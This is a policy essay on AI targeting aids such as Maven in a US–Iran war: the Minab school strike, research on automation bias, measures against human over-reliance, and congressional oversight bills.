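Military planning does work in stages like this. Defense One describes how planners turn a database of targets into a war plan, from which operations staff produce orders for individual units. A strike in the first hour of a war may therefore be based on a record that an analyst created years earlier. If US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four days, their pace over the last three days was a third of the first day's, as one would expect if planners had prepared the opening strikes in advance.

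Other evidence does suggest that people had too little time. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab school strike told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets (published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven had reduced much of that work to several minutes. Just Security adds that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the armed forces could process before Maven.

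Whether this was dangerous depends on which work the software replaced. If it replaced only searching and copying, the staff may have had as much time for judgment as before. But some of the time saved may have been time staff had spent looking at a site and considering whether its record was right, in which case the software reduced checking. The officials said that preparing the lists included assessing how each target served the aims of the operation, which takes some judgment.

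The press accounts are also inconsistent about what they count. They give roughly 1,000 as the number of targets that US forces selected on the first day, as the number they struck and, in The Decoder, as the number that Claude suggested. If all three figures were exact and described the same targets, nobody rejected any suggestions. More probably, reporters have used one number for several different things. It would help most to know how many of the software's proposals people turned down, but only the Pentagon could supply that figure.

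A slower pace later in the war does not prove that people checked targets more carefully. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Once a prepared list runs out, new targets have to come from recent detections, and some of those targets will be about to move. Reviewers could therefore have less time to check each target even if strikes become less frequent.

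International humanitarian law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that creates time pressure through its own choice of method cannot cite that pressure to excuse the precautions it skipped. The argument is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as when a launcher is about to fire, but a fixed building that had stood in the same place for years did not require a rushed attack.

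### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amnesty International puts the toll at 156 people, 120 of them children, and Iranian state media give 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school also had a website, but the main US targeting database still classed the site as a Guard facility. One American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system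 that was not connected to the database.

According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. If so, the age of the images cannot be the whole explanation, because commercial images of the site from 2018 already showed the walls and playground.

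Early accounts blamed people and their records. In March a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post that the first findings pointed to an American strike (story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Post described the probable cause as an intelligence error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concluded that the initial rush to blame AI was wrong. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that using AI in targeting was not the real problem.

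In July CNN reported that the targeting databases had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) also summarises CNN's report, in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, and writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had sensibly updated mobile and more threatening sites first, but the strikes began before they reached the rest.

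If this account is right, the commanders ignored a correct automated warning, which is the opposite of deferring to the machine. Minab resembles the *Vincennes* in that respect, except that the Minab commanders apparently understood the warning and had days rather than minutes to consider it. One source told CNN that the information was "obviously old".

Experienced officers could come to set such warnings aside because a notice that a record is old does not show that the record is wrong. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried the warning and six of those were no longer military sites. An officer who ignored it would be right 99 times in 100. But if rechecking a record took three hours, 100 analysts working nine-hour days could have rechecked all 600 in two days and found the six. (These numbers are invented too.) For fixed sites, commanders would probably have lost little by waiting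 two days except the surprise of hitting everything at once. If they wanted that surprise, they could have held back the flagged sites and struck the other 400 on time.

In September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Maven received the school's site with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

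On this account, the staff made an omission error. They assumed that nothing was wrong because they saw no alert, but the software was apparently never meant to raise one. Palantir denies that its product was at fault. A spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often expect more than the contract provides for.

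Palantir and the officials can both be right, the first about its contract and the second about the staff, because a decision aid can work as designed and still mislead people who believe it does more. The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are also consistent if the warnings appeared in the databases but not on the Maven screens that most staff were using, though neither account establishes this.

We can say with some confidence that the procedure failed. The school's record was wrong, a correction was in a system that did not feed the database, and commanders reportedly approved targets whose records they knew were out of date. Over-reliance on Maven probably contributed, but the evidence comes from unnamed officials' statements about an unpublished inquiry, which do not show how many people made the mistake or whether any of them could have stopped the strike. Maven passed on a false record that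 people had supplied, and no public evidence shows that an algorithm misidentified the school.

The Pentagon has not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error or formally accepted responsibility for it. Officials said in September that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

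United Nations investigators did not wait for them and found in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". That judgment does not depend on whether staff over-trusted Maven, because an attacker has a duty to verify a target whatever software it uses.

Another check might have caught the error. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site before the strike. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials could not tell whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. It would have drawn on different evidence, because these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target.

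A fairly inexpensive trial before the war could have exposed the staff's mistaken belief about Maven. Testers could have mixed 20 outdated records with several hundred good ones and asked a targeting cell to prepare a strike list. If the staff had approved the outdated records and said afterwards that they expected Maven to warn them, commanders would have known that the lack of a warning did not mean a record was current.

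Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. They should help, though they will help less if staff stop checking records themselves.

### The strikes nobody has checked

The Minab strike became widely known because the missiles killed more than a hundred children in a school with a website. A strike on an empty warehouse would probably not prompt an inquiry, so we can tell very little from the known errors about how often the campaign's targeting was wrong, or whether Maven made it better or worse.

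Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked. He said AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing practice, and he thinks the biggest risk is failing to check results afterwards. In testimony reported by Military Times, Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. A tool that compared new pictures of the Minab site with old ones might have spotted the fence. One surveillance tool reportedly did detect changes to the compound, but the finding never reached the main database.

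Investigators could learn a useful amount by checking a random sample of strikes. If they drew 300 from the 13,000 in the first month and every target matched its record, they could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent, which would still allow for up to 130 wrong targets. For any error they found, they could check the logs to see what the software had proposed, which warnings had appeared and how long anyone had looked at the target.

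## Measures against over-reliance and how well they work

It is easy to make analysts more sceptical of a targeting aid, for instance by telling them that it is often wrong, but harder to get them to reject more wrong nominations without also rejecting many valid ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a new measure raises the share of wrong nominations that analysts reject from 30 to 60 percent. They now approve 20 wrong nominations instead of 35. If the measure also raises the share of valid nominations they reject from 1 to 4 percent, they reject about 38 valid nominations instead of about 10. The measure is then worth having only if approving a wrong nomination does at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a valid one.

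Much of the research measures how often people accept wrong advice but not how often they reject good advice. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that the most common measure was how many people agreed with wrong advice.

### Training people to expect errors

Skitka tried three kinds of training on 144 students, who flew the simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against their instruments, and another that they must. She also required a third group to check, and taught them that people tend to over-rely on such aids and how the resulting errors happen. On average, the first group followed 3.8 of six wrong instructions, the second 3.3 and the third 2.6. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, so an order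 to verify had little effect by itself. Adding the explanation to that order reduced errors by about a third compared with the first group, and made the briefing only slightly longer.

None of the training reduced omission errors. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert. An analyst who has learned to doubt the label "launcher" may still not look for ambulances outside a clinic that is missing from the database. The students also flew soon after their lesson, so nobody knows how long the benefit would have lasted.

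General teaching about AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice. Knowledge of the job looks more useful. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 40 students assessed loans, and those who received information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. Among 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds, those with special training in wound care agreed with false advice less often, though people who seek out such training may be more careful anyway. The equivalent for a targeting cell is regular practice at finding launchers in unmarked images. This takes analysts off shift, but it helps them keep a skill they would otherwise lose by relying on the software.

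Practice with a system that fails can change people's trust in it, sometimes by too much. In one reviewed experiment, 116 people saw either an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. A supplier's demonstration, which naturally features successes, is therefore a poor introduction to a targeting aid, and so is a session made up entirely of failures. Analysts need to see the detector succeed and fail at about its real rates, first in clear weather and then in snow.

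Telling people how well their trust matches the system's performance may not be enough. Tatasciore and Loft gave such feedback to students running simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, and it did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

What analysts learn about a system's weak points can also become outdated when the software changes. In their brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues recommend that developers keep a system's design consistent through upgrades and explain to existing users any changes they make to it.

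### Looking before seeing the advice

An analyst could watch the unmarked video and record what she sees before the software shows its yellow box, much as the West Point cadets answered before they got any advice. Romeo and Conti cite two experiments, with 80 and 160 participants, on assessing a defendant's guilt. Participants who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to accept it when it was wrong.

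But in a trial with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, seeing the AI's advice before judging improved doctors' overall accuracy, although wrong advice misled them more. Doctors who judged first tended to stick to their answer when the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much afterwards when it agreed.

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. One version of the software showed its advice only after people gave their own answer, another only when they asked for it, and a third only after a wait. Other versions showed the advice immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. People followed wrong advice less often with the first three versions, and did about as well as with the others when the advice was right. They also trusted and liked those three versions less.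 An armed force that chooses an interface by asking analysts which one they prefer may well choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

In a targeting cell, the main drawback of judging before seeing the AI's suggestion is the time it takes. The pace the Army hopes for would allow 72 seconds per decision, and if a first look takes 20 seconds, it uses more than a quarter of that. Hurrying the rest of the decision could undo some of the benefit. In an experiment with 40 people who all judged first, an AI's suggestion influenced them more when they had less time to decide after seeing it.

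When the software finds a target in footage that nobody was watching, the analyst knows that the software chose the clip, so the clip itself is a hint even without the yellow box. Mixing in some clips that the software did not flag would weaken the hint, but she would have to look at those as well.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. Seeing why the software proposed a target should help an analyst spot bad reasoning, but some people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. Complicated explanations add to the work of deciding, while in a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple ones misled people most when the AI was wrong. Offering several types of explanation also did not help hospital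 staff catch errors when screening chemotherapy prescriptions.

People also misjudge how explanations affect them. In a National Intelligence University monograph, Hood (2023) reports that participants said they relied more on an AI agent's advice when it came with more explanation, but their reliance did not increase. Hood suggests that letting people choose how much explanation they get may help more than giving them more.

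Explanations can work when they make checking easier. In an experiment with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the effort it saves, so an easy explanation helps most on a hard task. For the "launcher" label, a useful explanation would be last week's image of the same street beside today's, because the analyst could check the label at a glance. A paragraph about the vehicle's length and arrival time would be useless because it would give her more claims to check.

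A display of uncertainty only shows a reviewer where to spend her time. Suppose the software marks 100 of 1,000 nominations as uncertain, including 35 of the 50 wrong ones. At three minutes each, she can check those 100 in five hours, instead of the 50 hours needed for all 1,000. But she will probably look less closely at the other 900, which still include 15 errors. The method also depends on confidence figures that are accurate in the present conditions. If a detector assigns high confidence to its errors in snow, the display would send her to the wrong cases. In Buçinca's study, participants followed more wrong advice with a simple display of uncertainty than with the versions that made them work for the advice.

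### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two kinds of software that deliberately get in the user's way. One, a reflection machine, asks questions about a recommendation before the user acts on it, such as why the system made it, what else could explain the evidence and what context might be missing. If it asked what else the vehicle could be, the analyst might rewind the video and see the buckets. Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to defer to such a tool than to an ordinary decision aid, because it asks questions instead of supplying answers.

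A defeater is a signal that gives the user a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, while a rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion. For the school in Minab, a notice that the record was old would have been an undercutting defeater, and the 2018 satellite image of painted walls beside a football pitch would have been a rebutting one.

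Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters, meaning evidence that a system's output is false, better suited to countering automation bias. The Minab strike gives that view some support. Warnings about old records reportedly did not stop the commanders, but a picture of the playground on the screen would presumably have made the strike harder to approve. Showing such a picture is also harder than issuing a warning, because somebody has to connect the system that holds it to the one that proposes targets.

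The case for reflection machines and defeaters rests more on argument than on trials, and their advocates admit several weaknesses. A reflection machine needs users who have at least a little time, so it suits planning a strike on a fixed building better than defending against an incoming missile. Users may also start answering its questions mechanically. A language model could vary the questions to prevent this, but over months the user and the model may adapt to each other until the questions no longer make the user think. Too many defeaters could overload users or lead them to dismiss the warnings out of habit, and nobody has established how many is too many.

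Older evidence also suggests caution about prompts. Half of the students in Skitka's training experiment saw the word "Verify" with every automated instruction, and it made no difference to their errors. A prompt that appears every time doesn't show users which instruction needs checking. Prompts can work, as the warning display did in the 2026 trial with doctors. But a minute of questions on each of 1,000 nominations would take almost 17 hours of staff time, so a cell would do better to save the questions for doubtful cases or strikes near homes.

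### Second reviewers and personal accountability

Skitka's team reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that pairs of students who shared a screen made as many errors as students who worked alone. A second review is more likely to help if the reviewer sees the evidence without the first analyst's verdict, and so cannot simply confirm it.

Even then, adding a second reviewer means rejecting more valid targets and spending more time on review. Suppose two reviewers each independently catch half of the wrong nominations and mistakenly reject 2 percent of the valid ones. If either can veto a target, wrong approvals fall from 25 to about 12 in the example with 50 wrong nominations in 1,000. The number of valid targets rejected rises from 19 to 38, and the review takes twice as many hours. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

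The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people are accountable for. In an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Those who had to answer only for keeping the aircraft symbol on its moving target showed no improvement. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated task closer to targeting, in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, except when the researchers held them accountable.

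Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, however, that making professional airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. These comparisons don't show that feeling accountable caused the better checking, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

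Other researchers found no benefit from holding people accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring trial in which 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Romeo and Conti report that stressing the participants' responsibility did not make them check more, but telling them that the system could err did. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) studied judgment without automation and found that having to justify an answer made people less confident but no more accurate.

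Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. The experiments with students suggest this is slightly too strong, but it is a fair warning against relying on a signature. An analyst whose superiors judge her by the number of targets she processes is much like the students who were held accountable only for their tracking. An analyst who will be blamed for wrong approvals but never for lost targets has a reason to reject good advice, so accountability has to cover both errors if it is to help.

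### Caseloads, planted errors and override logs

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer gives reviewers time to apply what they have learned. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that reviewers who are short of time and have productivity targets to meet come to accept the system's output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, and that this can be a rational response to the job. Training will not change this while the targets stay the same.

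If a proper check takes three minutes, a cell needs 50 reviewers working without a break, instead of 20, to make 1,000 decisions an hour. With two independent reviewers for each nomination, it needs 100. That is still about a twentieth of the size of the cell from the 2003 Iraq war, though many of those people had other jobs to do. An army could therefore add the reviewers and keep most of the promised saving in staff. If it cannot find them, it has to accept fewer targets or check only the riskiest ones properly.

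Commanders also need to find out when analysts have become careless in their checking. They can plant known-wrong cases in regular exercises and tell each analyst afterwards which ones she missed. Exercises are safer for this than live operations, where a planted target nomination could lead to a real strike if everybody approved it. The cases have to vary, or analysts will learn to recognise which ones are planted instead of learning to find errors.

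Logs of how often analysts override the software are easy to collect because the system can record them automatically. They can provide a warning: if the override rate falls from 6 percent to 1 percent and the software has not improved, someone should find out why. But investigators cannot use a log to tell good overrides from bad ones unless they know what each nominated object really was. Requiring a certain override rate would be worse than keeping no log, since analysts could meet the requirement by rejecting valid nominations at random.

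### A trial of the people and the software together

A commander cannot learn from these findings how well her own analysts will work with Maven. Hood advises managers to optimise the joint performance of people and AI as well as the AI's own error rate, which requires testing people and AI together before fielding. Skitka's flight experiment is a template for such a test because it included planted failures and a group without the aid.

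Suppose testers recruit 100 trained analysts and randomly assign half to work with the aid. The other half search the same footage and records without it, for the same number of hours. Both groups work in ordinary teams, by day and at night, with messages to answer and a commander asking for targets. The material comes from exercises and well-documented sites, so the testers know what was there.

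Each analyst with the aid reviews 300 nominations, of which six are wrong. Some of the six are commission traps, such as a water tanker labelled as a launcher. In others the vehicle is real, but the software gives no warning about a clinic next door. The testers also remove some real launchers from the software's output to see whether anyone still finds them. An error rate of 2 percent is low enough for analysts to come to trust the aid, and the 50 analysts together still make 300 decisions about wrong nominations. At three minutes each, the reviews take 15 hours per analyst, or about two working days.

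The armed force has to set its pass mark before anyone sees the results, and the mark has to cover both kinds of error. It might require that analysts approve fewer than 10 percent of the wrong targets and lose no more than 40 percent of the real ones. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the first condition, they could approve no more than about 20 of the 300. (That assumes independent decisions. An analyst who misses one error is likelier to miss the next, so a careful tester would want more cases.)

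With two further groups of 50 to try out countermeasures, the results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Group | Wrong targets approved, out of 300 | Real targets missed or rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 15 | 70% | For comparison |
| With the aid | 120 | 10% | Fails: too many wrong approvals |
| With the aid, own judgment first | 18 | 25% | Passes |
| With the aid and constant warnings | 10 | 75% | Fails: too many lost targets |

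A single accuracy score would rank the second group highest, because real targets far outnumber wrong ones. Without the unaided group, nobody would see that analysts using the aid with constant warnings find fewer real targets than unaided analysts do.

A system that passes could still cause harm. If 2 percent of nominations are wrong and analysts approve a tenth of those, they approve two wrong targets in every 1,000 nominations, or two an hour at the pace the Army hopes for. A commander who finds this unacceptable needs a stricter pass mark or a slower pace.

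Even a well-run trial would miss some dangers. Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Analysts who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, and two days are too short for them to lose skill or settle into bad habits. The result applies only to the version of the software they used. The trial also cannot show whether the orders that analysts work under are sound. If commanders allow strikes on people with a low score, as they reportedly did with Lavender, a cell could apply that rule perfectly, pass the trial and still kill many civilians.

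Repeating a shorter trial with new planted errors after each major update would reveal some of the decline in checking and some of the new faults. But each trial would take analysts away from their work, and commanders would be most tempted to skip it during a war.

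## How the United States Congress reviews autonomous weapons and AI decision aids

Commanders can order trials with planted errors, but no law requires them to. Congress could make such trials compulsory, withhold funding until they take place, or demand to see the results. In 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defence law, set out to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Most of the proposals specify who is accountable for a strike, but few would show whether that person checks the software's advice.

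### Why a law outlasts a directive

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon order, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it or waive parts of it. Changing a statute requires an act of Congress. The Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", so it cannot waive a testing rule that Congress writes into law.

Congress makes most of its rules for the armed forces in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets defence policy. Because it passes almost every year, it can carry clauses that would not pass alone. The Institute for Law & AI counts it among Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it already uses, though such an assessment can leave out the people who rely on the models.

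A statute doesn't guarantee that officials will do what it requires. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost leaders and many of its staff even though the law requires the Pentagon to run it. But because the law also lists specific duties, the inspector general could reject the Pentagon's claim of compliance.

Small Wars Journal reports that a Senate clause proposed by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, would turn a 2023 Pentagon policy on human responsibility into law. A later defense secretary could not then delete the policy. But if the law requires only "appropriate" human judgment, officials would still decide what is appropriate. They would have less discretion if the law required them to measure how many planted errors their operators approve.

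### Money, and the $55 billion request

The NDAA authorises programmes, while separate appropriations acts fund them. On 19 May 2026 Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, highlighted a request to expand the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems. The administration wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million in 2026 to $55 billion the following year, according to The Cipher Brief. At that level, the group would spend the equivalent of its 2026 budget every day and a half.

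A request this large gives Congress a chance to bargain. It could, for example, release the money in stages as each system passes its trials. But the administration sought $53.6 billion for drones, probably most of the same money, through budget reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass spending without minority votes. The request was part of a $350 billion package described in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December the package appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

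Senate appropriators had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into their regular yearly bill. The bill includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argues that progress on drones and other priorities depends on steady funding, which one-time money cannot replace. Yearly funding also helps oversight, because officials have to explain each year how they spent the previous year's money.

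Congress can also withhold small sums to get officials' attention. Field notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) that the Senate's defence bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Two sections of that bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees developmental testing. Another section withholds funds until the Pentagon reports on its procurement route for software.

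Decision aids are hard to control through the budget. An update could change how Maven ranks targets without costing more, so a committee would not see the change in the budget. Members are also reluctant to cut money for forces that are fighting. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reports that an amendment to stop paying for offensive operations against Iran failed along party lines. A revised proposal would exempt self-defence, but the administration already describes most of its operations against Iran as defensive.

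A proposed House amendment on AI has a similar weakness. The text, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would bar spending on advanced AI that poses an "unacceptable risk to human control". The defense secretary would decide which systems pose that risk, so a secretary who wanted to keep a system could decline to classify it that way. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

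### Reports to Congress

Congress has attached several reporting requirements to Directive 3000.09. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act also requires reports on waivers, including a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

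If the Pentagon complies, committee members should know far more than the public does about how the directive works in practice. But the reporting duties apply to autonomous weapons or to the directive, which is usually read as leaving out decision aids. For example, if only Pentagon policy required a trial of a new version of Maven and the Barrier Removal Board waived it, the duty to report waivers of the directive would not apply.

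The notice can also come too late to influence a decision. A department that changes its directive on the first day of a month can wait until the end of that month to tell Congress. Many strikes can take place in that time, as in the first month of the Iran war, when the attacking forces hit about 13,000 targets.

Members of Congress cannot discuss the contents of a classified report in public or show them to an outside specialist who might spot a gap. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow would know when to move his launchers. But secrecy is a poor reason not to collect such figures, because they can be given to members and staff with security clearances, who can compare a trial's results with officials' assurances.

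Even with full access, Congress would depend on what the Pentagon chooses to record. The Pentagon does not have to state in its yearly report on civilian casualties, required by section 1057 of an earlier NDAA, whether AI contributed to an incident, according to Military Times. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA has proposed adding that information. This would be a small change, but it would be useful only if someone had recorded what the software proposed, which warnings it displayed and what the analyst examined.

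Congress might be able to get some of those records from suppliers instead. But Defense Daily reports that late in 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress requests information about their work. Suppliers can still answer Congress, but probably more slowly, and the White House will know what lawmakers are looking for.

### Two hearings in 2026

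At the May hearing, Ernst asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping pace. Michael replied that the policy needed updating, but his answer, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, does not make clear whether anyone had done a formal review. Ernst had also warned that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She is a Republican, so concern about the speed of fielding extends beyond the president's opponents.

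The session lasted 85 minutes and also covered chip sales to China, laser weapons and the dispute with Anthropic. With so little time, a witness can avoid answering a difficult question by agreeing with its premise. Members would learn more if they asked in advance for a number, such as the share of wrong nominations that Maven users approved in the last exercise. It would also be useful to learn that nobody has measured it, if that is the case.

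In September the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which has leaders from both parties but cannot write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from research institutes, human-rights organisations and a university, none of whom represented the Pentagon.

This hearing dealt much more directly with over-reliance. Military Times quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wanted tests of whether operators can interrupt the system under realistic time pressure. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that a small change in the input can make a statistical AI system produce a very different output. He asked for special training for people who work on targeting. The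 witnesses could explain why an approval might mean little, but outsiders cannot count how often that happens.

Members of Congress in the minority also have difficulty getting information from the Pentagon. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the Minab school as a target. By the September hearing, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Individual members can write letters, but a committee's majority generally controls its subpoenas, which can compel people to testify or hand over documents.

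### Auditors and the records they depend on

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Pentagon's inspector general report to Congress, and their auditors can spend months on a question that a hearing covers in five minutes. But neither office can order a commander to change anything. When the GAO recommended measuring whether civilian-harm planning works, the Pentagon disagreed, and the GAO could not require it to comply.

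Congress can make such advice legally binding. Two sections of the House's defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would require the Pentagon to carry out GAO recommendations on the F-35 fighter. The Senate bill would do the same for GAO recommendations on exercises and wargames in the Indo-Pacific and the inspector general's recommendations on the welfare of military working dogs. A similar clause could require the Pentagon to measure civilian-harm planning, a step it rejected.

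But auditors work mostly from records. If nobody counted the wrong nominations that a targeting cell approved last year, an auditor can report that the count is missing but probably cannot reconstruct it. Congress could instead bring in the GAO before a trial starts, to check that the planted errors are realistic, keep the list of them and observe the trial. The result would then not depend entirely on the department being tested.

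### Six Senate bills judged by one test

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, which Just Security compares section by section. Nearly all of them treat human judgment as the main safeguard. The table shows whether each bill's most relevant clause would detect or prevent over-reliance on a decision aid.

| Bill | Senators | Most relevant clause | Would it detect or prevent over-reliance? |
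|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Tests throughout a system's life; categories based on the human judgment needed | Only if the tests include users |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | Tests of how people and machines interact, with civilians realistically present | Likely to detect it |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Comparison of a system's error rate with that of trained operators | No |
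| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs | Could prevent some, but not when the software is confidently wrong |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Training in working with machines; records of targeting decisions | Might prevent some and help investigators detect it later |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act | Kelly and Cotton | Study of when AI improves or weakens human performance | Likely to detect it, but prevents nothing directly |

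Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) has the strongest rules on testing. They would apply to every procurement route, so the Pentagon could not avoid a trial by choosing a faster route. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It might not cover Maven, even though Maven seems to fit the quoted description, because a Pentagon lawyer could argue, as many do about Directive 3000.09, that software on a headquarters screen is not part of a weapon.

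Schiff would also make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This would make it easier to identify who is responsible for a bad strike. Experiments on accountability have had mixed results, so it may not make that commander check more carefully.

Of the six bills, the WARP Act deals most directly with the people using the software. It would make the Pentagon study how AI affects their performance and skills, identify the jobs where the effects matter most and propose ways to reduce the harm. The study could run the West Point experiment with rare errors, or test analysts on unmarked images before and after a year of using Maven. Either would be better than a survey asking them whether they feel confident. The bill is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, which would help its chances in a divided government.

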